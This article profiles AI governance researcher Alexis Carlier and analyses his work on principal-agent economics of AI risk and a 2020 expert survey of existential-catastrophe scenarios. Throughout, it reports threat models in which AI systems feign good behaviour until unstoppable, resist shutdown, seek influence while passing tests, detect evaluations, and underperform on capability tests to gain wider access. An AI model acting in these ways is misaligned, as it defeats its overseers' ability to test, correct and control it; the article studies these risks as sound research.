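# Alexis Carlier: Work and Public Views on AI Risk, Governance and Security

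## Alexis Carlier's career and the debate he joined

Alexis Carlier is a co-founder and chief executive of Asymmetric Security, a company that uses artificial intelligence to investigate cyberattacks. Before that, he researched the risks and governance of AI in Oxford around 2020 and 2021, and later AI security at RAND, an American policy research organisation. He co-wrote nearly all of his published work, which covers how AI could cause a catastrophe, what researchers expect and disclose about such harms, and what rules and internal checks AI companies should work under.

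### Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments, companies and other institutions should handle advanced AI. In 2020 it was a small group inside the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed until the university closed it in 2024. In the *GovAI Annual Report 2020*, the group's director, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, counted nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. Dafoe argued that the group should gather many kinds of expertise because nobody yet knew what technical or geopolitical form the problem would take.

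Carlier dates his own part in this to 2020 and 2021. In early 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *AGI-Pilled Cyber Defense*, he said he had been on GovAI's "early team" when very few people were working out what would follow if AI became much more important. He wrote an essay with Dafoe on new institutions for AI governance and a list of research ideas with Markus Anderljung, a GovAI colleague. He also worked on *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), a study of the ethics statements that machine learning researchers attach to their papers. It lists his affiliation as the Future of Humanity Institute.

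By then GovAI was leaving Oxford. Ben Garfinkel (2022), who had become acting director, names Carlier as Head of Strategy in *GovAI Annual Report 2021* and credits the move chiefly to him, Anderljung (Head of Policy) and Anne le Roux (Head of Operations). Over several months they completed the departure and arranged for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, to act as fiscal sponsor, which let GovAI operate under an existing legal entity. They also restructured its management and raised $3.8 million. Garfinkel writes that a main result of leaving was greater freedom in hiring, fundraising and choosing programmes.

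Biographies of Carlier differ on whether he founded GovAI. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, places him on the "founding team". Entrepreneur First, an investor that brings prospective company founders together, says he cofounded GovAI, "spinning it out of an Oxford research institute". GovAI's own documents suggest that it started earlier and that other people founded it. The group was publishing annual reports by 2018, Garfinkel had spent five years there by the end of 2021, and he calls Dafoe "our founder". On its people page, GovAI also credits an affiliate who previously worked for OpenAI with helping to co-found and lead the organisation.

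The biographies most likely refer to different events. Carlier did not start the Oxford research group, but he was one of the three people who did most to set up the independent nonprofit in 2021, and Entrepreneur First's wording links the claim to that separation. "Head of Strategy" is the most reliable description of his role because the organisation itself used it while he held the post.

### RAND and Asymmetric Security

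Carlier probably moved from GovAI to RAND between April 2023 and July 2024. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) still listed him at GovAI in April 2023, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) listed him at RAND in Washington, DC, in July 2024. Bylines can lag behind a move, however, and the public biographies do not give the dates he joined or left RAND.

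His rank there is also uncertain. MATS calls him a former "AI security fellow", while Entrepreneur First says he led AI security programmes. Startup Mag (2026), a British business site, says he led such programmes at both RAND and the University of Oxford. No other source in the record supports the Oxford claim, which may be a garbled account of his years at GovAI. A fellow can run a programme, so the first two descriptions could both be true. The title of fellow is safer to use because it claims less, and Entrepreneur First benefits when its founders look impressive.

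Carlier then joined Entrepreneur First's programme to build a company combining AI and cybersecurity, and looked for a partner with first-hand experience of security work. He found Zainab Ali Majid, who had spent more than five years at Stroz Friedberg leading investigations of break-ins at large companies. They started Asymmetric Security in 2025. Entrepreneur First names the two as founders, while Startup Mag also lists Pippa Thompson. The company announced itself publicly in January 2026. It has offices in London and San Francisco, according to Arghire's report for the trade publication SecurityWeek, *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding*.

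Carlier and Majid also share a mentoring stream at MATS, where they supervise research on security and on tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models. No reliable public source describes Carlier's education. Arghire lists Oxford, Stanford and Cambridge among the places the founders came from, but doesn't say which founder came from which university.

When Asymmetric Security launched, Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that few people were more "AGI-pilled" than Carlier. The term is slang for someone who is convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming and acts on that belief. Carlier accepted the description on The Cognitive Revolution, saying that he had built his career on the premise that AI would matter a great deal and that the company would be worth much less if that premise proved false.

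### The co-authors

Carlier has repeatedly worked with three collaborators on risk and policy research. One is Tom Davidson, who worked with him on a 2020 study that applied the economics of delegation to AI. Davidson is better known for research on how quickly AI could speed up its own development, which he did at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and then at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford.

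In August 2020, Carlier surveyed specialists with Jonas Schuett and Sam Clarke, an AI governance researcher who was the survey's first author. The project grew out of two programmes for people entering the field, the AI Safety Camp and the Future of Humanity Institute's summer fellowship. Schuett, who trained in law, became Carlier's most frequent collaborator on policy. While at GovAI, Schuett was first author of the 2023 paper on ethics boards and the 2024 chapter on regulation.

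### Alignment and existential catastrophe

In 2020 Carlier joined a debate about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. The word "try" excludes failures of skill, such as a medical system that aims for the right diagnosis but misreads the scan. A system that aims for something else, such as high approval scores from the doctors who review it, is misaligned, and more skill may make it worse.

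Some researchers believe that misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The term covers human extinction and any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential or of its influence over the future. It would include a world in which people live in comfort but can never again decide anything important. The researchers disagreed about how this could happen, and by 2020 there were several quite different accounts.

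### The fast takeover

The oldest of these accounts comes from Bostrom, especially his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. Each improvement makes the next one easier, and the system soon far surpasses its makers and every rival system.

Its goal, however, is not quite the one its makers intended. Whatever its goal, a sufficiently capable system has reason to gather power and resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and raw materials, and almost none can be reached once the system is switched off. While it is still weak, it also has reason to behave well, because its makers would shut it down if it openly defied them. Their tests then look reassuring until the system no longer needs their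 permission.

Bostrom's well-known illustration is a system told to make as many paperclips as possible. Without any malice toward people, it turns the Earth into paperclips and paperclip factories because people and their cities are made of atoms it can use.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, summarized the account for their respondents in one sentence: a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of complete world domination and leaves a future with very little of what people value. They named this the "Superintelligence" scenario but later thought the name was a mistake, because Bostrom's book contains many scenarios and this is only the one that most readers remember.

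### Christiano's two failures

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI and a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, published a short essay called "What failure looks like" in March 2019. He described two ways AI could go wrong, both involving many systems spread throughout the economy. Both are slower than a sudden coup by one malicious machine, which he thought was probably not how failure would happen.

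Part 1 of the essay describes a measurement problem. Developers train AI systems by trial and error against some score, so the systems become very good at what people can measure and improve much less at what they can't. Christiano's examples include the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. If a city let an AI system make policing decisions and judged it by the number of reports, the system could lower that number by catching burglars, but also by making complaints tedious to file or persuading residents that their streets are safe.

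At first people notice such tricks and correct the measure. As the systems grow more capable, they get around the corrections in ways that fewer people can follow, while companies, investors and voters rely on figures that look excellent. People lose control gradually, as their own reasoning stops having much effect on where society goes. Clarke and colleagues described the result as a permanent loss of "some influence over the future", which is milder than extinction and harder to recognise as a catastrophe.

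Part 2 describes how training could accidentally produce systems that seek influence. Developers keep the versions of a system that score well, without knowing in detail why they do. A system might score well because it is aiming at its task, or because it is aiming at influence and good work is, for now, the best way to get it, since people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. Both kinds of system would pass the same tests. If influence-seeking is a common way of scoring well, training could fill the economy with such systems before anyone detects one.

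In this scenario, a country uses such systems to run freight, trading and much of the police. In normal times the systems do their jobs because they gain from doing so. Then a war, natural disaster or large cyberattack disrupts the routine, and some of them can gain more by seizing resources than by continuing their work. Their failure puts other systems in conditions they weren't trained for, and those fail too. People depend on the systems for food and public order, so they cannot simply switch them all off. In the survey's wording, humanity becomes extinct or otherwise permanently loses all influence over the future.

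### Why critics asked for closer analysis

In a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Garfinkel, Carlier's colleague at GovAI, made one of the most thorough criticisms of the older arguments. According to GovAI's summary, he objected that they often relied on loosely defined abstractions, such as "goals" and "optimisation power", and on toy thought experiments. He doubted that these were strong evidence.

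The paperclip story, for example, starts with an AI system that is already enormously capable and has a badly chosen goal. In practice, a system's abilities and behaviour develop together during training, so developers who see a weak version doing something absurd have a chance to change it before they build a strong one. The story depends on capability increasing too abruptly for developers to have that chance, and Garfinkel thought the case for such a jump was weak.

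He also questioned the argument that very powerful AI systems will probably be dangerous because most possible goals would make them so. Developers do not pick goals at random from all conceivable goals, so even if most would be dangerous, we can infer little from that about the systems people will actually build.

These objections, if correct, weaken the argument that AI is dangerous, but they are not evidence that AI is safe. Garfinkel himself still considered work on AI safety and governance very valuable.

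Christiano's scenarios avoid part of this criticism because neither requires a sudden leap by a single system, but hardly anyone had examined them. Bostrom had defended his view at book length. Clarke and colleagues complained that the alternatives existed mostly as blog posts, which lacked the detail of a book and the rigour of peer review. They referred readers to Garfinkel, Richard Ngo and Tom Adamczewski, who had discussed the same problem. Adamczewski had pointed out in 2019 that people worried about AI were moving from Bostrom's argument to newer ones that nobody had set out as carefully.

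Many questions about the newer scenarios therefore had no worked-out answer. These included why a city would keep trusting its crime figures for decades, and how much influence an AI system could gain while still doing its job.

The economist Robin Hanson made a more definite challenge, arguing that Christiano was describing an ordinary delegation problem on a huge scale and that economists' research on delegation gave strong reason to doubt losses of that size. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined whether Hanson was right. Christiano, Hanson and Garfinkel commented on their work.

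## Theory: what the economics of delegation can say about AI risk

### Hanson's challenge

An employer who cannot watch her staff and a patient who relies on a doctor face a similar problem. Each is a principal who gives a task to an agent, someone who has other interests and knows or does things the principal cannot see. Economists have studied this problem for decades. One measure of its cost is the agency rent, which is what the agent gains above the minimum that would make it take the job.

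In 2019 Robin Hanson used this research against Christiano's account of how people could gradually lose control to AI. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that losses from delegation should grow roughly in proportion to the work delegated, so if AI lets people do twice as much, they should expect to lose about twice as much to imperfect delegation and still be better off. As Hanson read him, Christiano expected the losses to grow so fast that people would end up far worse off than before. Hanson knew of nothing in the economic literature to support that.

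Hanson also wrote that economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume a perfectly rational agent, which is as smart as an agent can be, and the rents are still modest. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing more capable people. Hanson allowed that AI might be a special case, but he put the burden of argument on those who think so.

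### How an agency rent arises

Suppose a company hires an agent for a job that either succeeds or fails. Working hard costs the agent 10 and gives a 0.8 chance of success. Shirking costs nothing and gives a 0.3 chance. The company sees only the result, so it pays a wage *w* for success and nothing for failure, and it cannot fine the agent. The agent will work only if

0.8*w* − 10 ≥ 0.3*w*,

which means that *w* must be at least 10 / (0.8 − 0.3) = 20. An agent who works then receives 0.8 × 20 = 16 on average. Ten of that covers the effort, and the other 6 is the rent. The agent would take the job for an average of 10, but at that price it would shirk.

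Laffont and Martimort's *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001), a standard text on contracts, confirms the figure. It derives a rent of *p*₀*c* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀) for an agent who cares only about average pay and has no money to lose. Here *c* is the cost of effort, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the chances of success with and without it. A more general version of the formula also covers an agent who can pay a limited fine. The table applies these formulas to variations on the example.

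| Change to the example | Pay for success | Fine for failure | Average net pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Shirking succeeds 0.1 of the time | 14.3 | 0 | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| Shirking succeeds 0.6 of the time | 50 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| The agent can pay a fine of 2 | 18 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| The agent can pay a fine of 6 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 0 |

The rent falls when results reveal more about effort. The lecture notes *Microeconomics 2* (2012) show that extra evidence also lowers it. Suppose an inspector is twice as likely to approve the job after hard work as after shirking. If the company pays only when the job succeeds and the inspector approves, the rent drops from 6 to about 2.3.

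Delegation can also cause the company a loss that doesn't benefit the agent. If success is worth 30, hard work adds 15 to the expected value of the job, more than the 10 it costs. But the company would have to pay 16 to get it, so it does better to pay nothing and accept the shirking. Hanson calls this kind of loss "agency failure", as distinct from rent.

Fines can remove the rent even though the company still cannot see the agent's effort. With pay of 14 and a fine of 6, shirking earns the agent nothing on average, and working earns it exactly the cost of its effort. Hidden effort therefore produces a rent in this model only when punishment is limited. In practice it usually is, because most agents could not pay a very large fine.

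Carlier and Davidson originally wrote in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that diverging interests and imperfect monitoring mean agents "will get some rents". Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent participant in debates about AI alignment, asked for a source. He had found a model in a lecture that had both features but no rents, and he suspected that rents came instead from a lack of competition between agents. Carlier and Davidson agreed that the sentence was inaccurate, changed "will" to "could" and thanked him in a footnote. They still thought rents were likely, because eliminating them would require something close to perfect competition.

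The worked example gives Dai a better answer. The company makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and it would still pay the rent of 6 even if it had a thousand identical applicants. An applicant who offers to do the job for 15 on success is not a better deal, because the applicant will shirk at that price. Competition helps if the company can find an agent whose shirking is easier to detect, or one who can put down a deposit, which works like a fine. Laffont and Martimort's chapter on hidden effort answers Dai's question directly, but the reply he received in the comments referred him to their pages on agents with hidden costs, which is a different problem.

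### Ordinary rents and a later loss

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required extremely high rents. He said it did not, and that AI systems could collect ordinary rents while people kept getting richer in absolute terms. But humanity, until then the only superpower, would have a competitor. Christiano compared this to the rise of China, which he thought made Americans better off unless it led to conflict. People's share of influence over the future would shrink, and they could lose much more in a war or a race for scarce resources.

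On this account, the main loss comes later and outside the delegated task. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who spends her earnings on a gun and shoots the principal. The shooting harms the principal, but that harm is not an agency rent. Economists' models can help estimate how much an agent earns, but not what the agent will do with the money. They concluded that the literature neither conflicts with Christiano's scenario nor shows whether the later losses are plausible.

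Hanson disagreed with this reading. In the comments under his post, he told Christiano that the essay was clearly about agency failures, since it described machines that pursue what people measure and subtly manipulate them. He said the fear that AI would simply become richer than people was much older. Carlier and Davidson conceded that Hanson's interpretation had been reasonable, because Christiano had written that people would be getting richer "for a while". Garfinkel had apparently read the essay as Hanson did. He thought history was evidence against its first part, since societies have relied on more and more proxies since the industrial revolution and life has kept improving.

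Their defence therefore works best for the scenario as Christiano later clarified it. In the original essay, some of the harm happens within the delegated task. A police system that persuades residents they are safe when they are not is doing its job badly, and economists' work on hidden actions applies directly to that.

The size of the rents matters even on the clarified version. Hanson and Christiano agreed that AI systems would get rich through rents, because the rest of what they earn could go to their owners. Carlier and Davidson expected two opposing effects on the size of rents. More complex and opaque tasks are harder to monitor, which raises rents, but AI systems are easy to copy, which could increase competition and lower rents. Copying may lower rents less than it seems, since copies of one system would all have the same incentive problem, and choosing among identical agents would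 not change the rent in the example above.

An AI system would also have to be able to keep what it gained. Carlier and Davidson mention money in a bank account, computer hardware and influence over people. A system would have difficulty keeping any of these if its operators switched it off after each task.

### The action nobody foresaw

The sudden takeover that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described fits the principal-agent framework more closely, because the system does the damage while carrying out its task. Hanson's challenge could apply here too, since the implied loss to the principal is enormous. Carlier and Davidson replied that the danger comes from an action the principal has not thought of, whereas in the vast majority of economists' models the principal knows every action the agent could take.

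That assumption matters because a principal who knows that the agent might do something catastrophic can write the contract to discourage it or refuse to delegate. A commenter under Hanson's post pointed out that a rational principal in the standard model always does at least as well as she would by keeping full control. Economists who find modest rents in such models have excluded the danger of catastrophe by assumption, so their results are not evidence that it is small.

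The microeconomist Daniel Garrett illustrated the point for the authors. Suppose a principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide and believes that capturing carbon is the only way to do it. If the agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also reduce carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone, the principal has given it an incentive to kill everyone. Garrett said economists' work should not lead anyone to think such incentives are impossible. He suggested economists may have given the case little attention because the conclusion follows so immediately.

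A few economists have nevertheless modelled unaware principals. In one model, an employer does not know that a worker can improve short-run results in ways that reduce the employer's future benefit. The worker does so and the employer loses. Carlier and Davidson learned nothing from this result beyond what was already in the assumptions, and they expected the same of similar models of AI. The real disagreement is about the assumptions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks designers can easily rule out harmful actions by adding simple terms to a system's objective. No agency model could show whether a particular designer had covered every case.

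Hanson objected that the conclusions of the supply and demand model also follow quickly from its assumptions, yet economists find it useful. Real principals also overlook things, and if that explained a large share of agency failures, economists would have good reason to model it. So he thought the authors should either claim that unawareness of an AI's options is very different from ordinary unawareness or accept that someone ought to build the models.

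The authors accepted part of this. They said other economists might have disagreed with the ones they consulted. They also agreed that the takeover scenario requires unawareness on a very different scale from anything in ordinary human dealings, and that this counts against it. But they argued that such unawareness would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence. Their argument therefore depends on that gap, which Garfinkel had already questioned.

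### How well the models transfer to AI

Carlier and Davidson thought the most serious general difficulty was that economists rarely study an agent more capable than its principal. After what they called extensive searching and conversations with several contract theorists, they found two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them this reflects the questions economists ask. In a typical problem, a consumer or worker makes mistakes when dealing with a sophisticated firm, so the agent is the weaker party.

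Hanson told Christiano that models with limited principals and perfectly rational agents existed and did not show huge additional rents. When a reader asked which models he meant, Hanson linked to a general literature search and later to three papers. The reader replied that none of the three combined a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent.

LessWrong, the forum that published Carlier and Davidson's post, selected it for special promotion, but its curators criticised the evidence on this point. Much of the argument depends on Carlier and Davidson's failure to find relevant papers, and they had not described how they searched, so readers could not repeat the search or see what it might have missed. The complaint is fair, although Hanson's failure to produce a clear counterexample gives the negative result some support. A documented search would have given it more.

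The models are also brittle, meaning that small changes in their assumptions can produce very different results. In the worked example, if greater intelligence helps an agent pass off poor work as good, so that shirking succeeds with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, the rent rises from 6 to 30. If it instead halves the cost of honest work, the rent falls to 3. The theory doesn't determine which effect would be larger for AI, so it is hard to justify either Hanson's general rule that losses grow in step with output or the opposite rule.

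Hanson replied that thousands of critics have said economic theory depends on doubtful assumptions, and that the same complaint would fit any theory in any field. The authors answered that they did not reject economic theory, since they hoped for new agency models, but that existing models were brittle and described different situations. Hanson said "brittle" and "limited" were exactly the generic complaints he meant.

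He is right about brittleness, since that alone would count equally against applying the theory to ordinary firms. But his reply does not affect the authors' more specific points, that Christiano's main loss happens outside the delegated task and that most models leave no room for an unforeseen action. The first point is also why they called rents too narrow a measure of how badly delegation to AI could go.

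Hanson also complained that Carlier and Davidson had misdescribed him. They wrote that he believed the literature gave "strong evidence" against such high rents, but he said he had only placed the burden of argument on people who think AI is radically different. The distinction matters because Carlier and Davidson mainly show that existing models are uninformative about these scenarios. This is a good answer to anyone who offers the models as strong evidence, but it does less to meet Hanson's demand for a positive reason to expect AI to be a special case.

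Most of the literature also assumes that somebody will enforce the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) note in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the enforcer could be a court, or private parties who cut off relations with anyone who breaks an agreement. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019) argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that Hanson's case depends entirely on such institutions being able to restrain AI. He answered the example of the child monarch with real child monarchs, including Edward V of England, whose protector deposed him and probably had him killed. One commenter objected that the list proves little unless advisers depose children more often than they depose adult rulers.

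Carlier and Davidson agreed that enforcement could fail if AI systems became too powerful for human institutions to punish. But they adopted Garfinkel's suggestion that if people could not enforce contracts with AI, they would soon notice and stop using it, so contracts are probably enforceable wherever AI is in use. This is the weakest step in their argument. A commenter pointed out that it assumes people would have a chance to learn from mistakes. They would not if capabilities jumped suddenly, or if a system behaved well until nobody could stop it. People might also tolerate small losses for years because the benefits were larger.

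Another commenter thought the whole dispute was misconceived because developers will set an AI system's motives directly instead of signing a contract with it. The authors agreed that enforcement was not a decisive objection to using the literature and said they should have made this clearer. However, setting a system's motives reliably is the alignment problem itself, so the difficulty remains.

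Carlier and Davidson worried least about wages. AI systems will probably not be paid, but a model could replace wages with computing power, and the rent would then be extra computing power that the system could use for its own purposes. Economists have also studied "optimal delegation", in which the principal pays nothing and chooses which actions the agent may take. Carlier and Davidson compared this to confining an AI system, but they did not expect it to help, because economists assume that the confinement works.

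In July 2020, Garfinkel wrote that he was "pretty persuaded" by their conclusion, though he thought the subject needed more work. His endorsement carries some weight because he was a critic of the older arguments, but he was also a colleague who had helped with the post.

### What later models added

Carlier and Davidson found no research on how much rent AI systems might extract, and they ended by hoping that new agency models could show this. Several researchers have since applied the principal-agent framework to AI, but most have asked how to delegate safely to a system that may be misaligned.

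*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a principal who can neither punish an AI system nor restrict its options. Instead, the principal runs the task many times in a test environment and limits the system's memory so that it can't tell a test from the real thing. If nine of ten runs are tests, a misaligned system that misbehaves at a random point has a nine in ten chance of exposing itself for no gain. It may misbehave anyway, and the principal catches it, or it may behave well throughout and do the work properly. With enough tests, one effect or the other can become as strong as the principal likes.

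The economics blog Marginal Revolution welcomed the paper and commented that its approach tends to make successful alignment more likely. That depends on whether developers can keep real systems uncertain about whether they are being tested. The screening effect persists if a system gets partial clues, but *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) cites evidence that leading models can tell tests from real use at rates well above chance. Chen and colleagues show how a principal could limit the harm from misalignment, but they do not estimate what an AI system would earn.

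*Friend or Foe* (2025) studies the case where tests have not revealed whether a system is aligned. A designer asks the system for a probability distribution and then makes the decision that looks best according to it. An aligned system reports the truth, while a misaligned one tries to harm the designer but must keep its lies plausible to escape detection. The designer can therefore limit the damage by controlling what information the system gets and how much discretion it has. The model considers the designer's best and worst outcomes, and the misaligned system is not motivated by pay. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) examine when imperfect alignment is good enough to justify delegating at all, but not what the agent earns.

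*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* comes closest to the research on optimal delegation that Carlier and Davidson had set aside. In its model, a human who doesn't know an AI system's capability or preferences commits in advance to a policy on what the system may do. The system then observes the state of the world, such as which disease a patient has, and acts. Leading AI companies already have such policies, which tie deployment to capability test results. If a lower score brings wider access, a capable system has a reason to underperform. The nearest thing to a rent in this model would be the extra freedom a system gains by hiding its ability. A theoretical model can show where that incentive arises, but it cannot measure the gain for any actual system.

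Two other papers apply the framework without building such a model. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, takes two forms that economists already know. The system may misbehave now and conceal it, which is a hidden action, or behave well to win trust for later, which hides what type of agent it is. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) traces misalignment to badly specified objectives, unequal information and conflicts among the people a system affects. It concludes that managing misalignment is mainly a task for governance.

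None of this work provides the estimate that Carlier and Davidson wanted, partly for practical reasons. To calculate the rent in the worked example, we need to know the agent's cost of effort and how often shirking would succeed. Economists can learn something about a worker's cost of effort from the wages she accepts and the jobs she turns down. They don't have this evidence for most AI systems, which have never been offered jobs they could turn down, and it is unclear what would count as effort for these systems.

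## Surveys and document studies: which risks researchers expected and disclosed

Economic models could not show which risk scenarios were likely, so in August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked specialists which ones they thought likely. They published an abbreviated version of the results in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Analysing a scenario in detail takes a long time, so they hoped to learn which ones deserved the effort. They also wanted to make the full range of expert opinion visible, because leading researchers' views influence the rest of the field.

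### What the survey asked

Of the 135 researchers in AI safety and governance invited to take the survey, 75 (56%) replied. Some were independent, but most worked at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy.

The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the one that had happened. Three involve misaligned AI: the fast takeover by a single hostile system, which the survey called "Superintelligence", and the two failures from Christiano's 2019 essay. The other two involve deliberate human acts. In "War", people cause the catastrophe in a conflict that would not have been so destructive without AI. In "Misuse", someone intentionally uses AI to cause it outside such a war. Respondents could also assign probability to "other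 scenarios", and were told to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

Each answer is a conditional probability, so it gives a scenario's share of the risk, not the size of the risk. A respondent who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and gives war a share of 12.5%, puts the chance of a catastrophe through war at 0.10 × 0.125, or 1.25%. Another respondent could give the same answer for war but put the overall risk at 50%, which would make the chance of a catastrophe through war 6.25%, five times as high.

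### What the researchers answered

The median answer for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. These medians add up to about 80% at most, even though the scenarios together cover every way a catastrophe could happen. The total can fall short of 100% because a median is the middle answer, and the middle answers for different scenarios can come from different people. In the invented example below, each researcher's answers add up to 100%.

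| | Takeover | War | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Researcher B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Researcher C | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The medians add up to only 30%. They are identical even though the three researchers disagree completely, so similar medians do not show that anyone considers the scenarios equally likely.

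The means were 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". They add up to slightly more than 100%, probably because respondents skipped some scenarios and some scenarios overlap.

The median respondent assigned 50% of the risk to the three misaligned-AI scenarios combined. This is more than the sum of the scenarios' separate medians because it is the median of respondents' totals. The typical respondent therefore placed half of the risk outside these scenarios, although most discussion in the field concerned misaligned systems taking control.

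Individual opinions were much stronger than the medians suggest. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. Yet 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, and 64% did so for at least three. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were 5% or lower and another quarter were 20% or higher.

Clarke and colleagues also found that answers lay 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean on average, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option, the average distance would have been about 28 points. By this measure, they were between one third and two thirds of the way from perfect agreement to complete polarisation.

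Respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as sure as they would be about the odds of a fair die). Some described the "other scenarios" they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in public. The authors concluded that researchers should examine the neglected scenarios more closely and look for new ones. They acknowledged that lasting disagreement might mean such work is hard, but thought few people had seriously tried.

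Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. The authors noted that these respondents may have come to expect another scenario to happen first, rather than lost faith in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument. Nearly all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. A researcher who started with one scenario in mind and later learned of four more would have to divide the same 100% among all five, even if she still found the original argument just as convincing.

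The authors did not publish the full results, but Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described some of them in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The median estimate of the overall risk was about 10%, with individual estimates ranging from 0.1% to 100%. Respondents put the risk over the next 50 years at about 5%, rising to about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent it. People in policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried more about misaligned systems. Specialists may understand the dangers in their own area better, or they may have chosen it because they already feared them.

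Alexander concluded that even people working on alignment mostly put the chance of human extinction from unaligned AI at around 10%, but the survey suggests a lower number. The 10% covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including war, misuse and outcomes that people survive. If half of it comes from misaligned AI, the risk from misalignment is roughly 5%, and extinction is only part of that.

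### How far to trust the answers

People rarely choose to work on AI safety unless they already think AI is dangerous, so the sample is weak evidence of how worried other AI researchers were. The conditional question makes this less of a problem, because someone who doubts that a catastrophe will happen can still have a view on how it would. But people outside this community might have named quite different scenarios. The one-hour rule adds another bias, since people who find a scenario implausible are less likely to have spent an hour thinking about it.

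The scenarios also overlapped. If influence-seeking AI systems seized power during a war between countries, a respondent could reasonably count that as either scenario. The label "Superintelligence", which the authors later regretted, may have led some people to rate Bostrom's whole book instead of the one scenario the survey described.

The survey also defined the catastrophe loosely, counting any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. The authors had meant to include such cases but agreed that respondents might not have realised this.

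In October 2021, Clarke warned that the people running a survey can miss problems like this and combine answers to different questions as though everyone had answered the same one. Clarke thought that more open questions would have helped and that interviews might have suited such a small group better. The team had no experience with surveys and had not registered its hypotheses before collecting the data. It also had to rewrite its conclusions after early readers found flaws in them.

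These weaknesses make it pointless to compare a median of 10% with one of 12.5%. The finding that researchers disagreed is more reliable, but vague questions probably inflated the amount of disagreement, since people who interpret a scenario differently will rate it differently.

One commenter tried to set priorities from the results by matching each scenario with a field of work that would make it less likely, and concluded that improving cooperation was half as important as solving the hard form of the alignment problem. The authors replied that the estimates were too uncertain for this and the scenarios overlapped too much. Fields and scenarios also do not match one to one, since better cooperation could make both war and misaligned AI less likely. The authors thought comparing specific plans would be more useful.

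The commenter answered that uncertain estimates are still worth using when nobody has better ones, and that broad comparisons take little effort. This is a fair defence of ranking the risks roughly by size. But a funder also needs to know how much of a risk the next project would remove, and the survey had no question about that.

### Whether opinion has moved

Recent surveys used different questions, so they give only a rough idea of changes since 2020. The most similar respondents are 59 people who attended a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk in early 2026. In a poll before the meeting, their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. This is well above the 10% from 2020, but the question covered all causes, not only AI.

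Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average, the group leaned slightly towards devoting fewer resources to preventing takeover by misaligned AI. They may still consider misaligned AI the bigger danger, since the poll asked where additional resources should go. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them reading that promoted concern about human takeovers.

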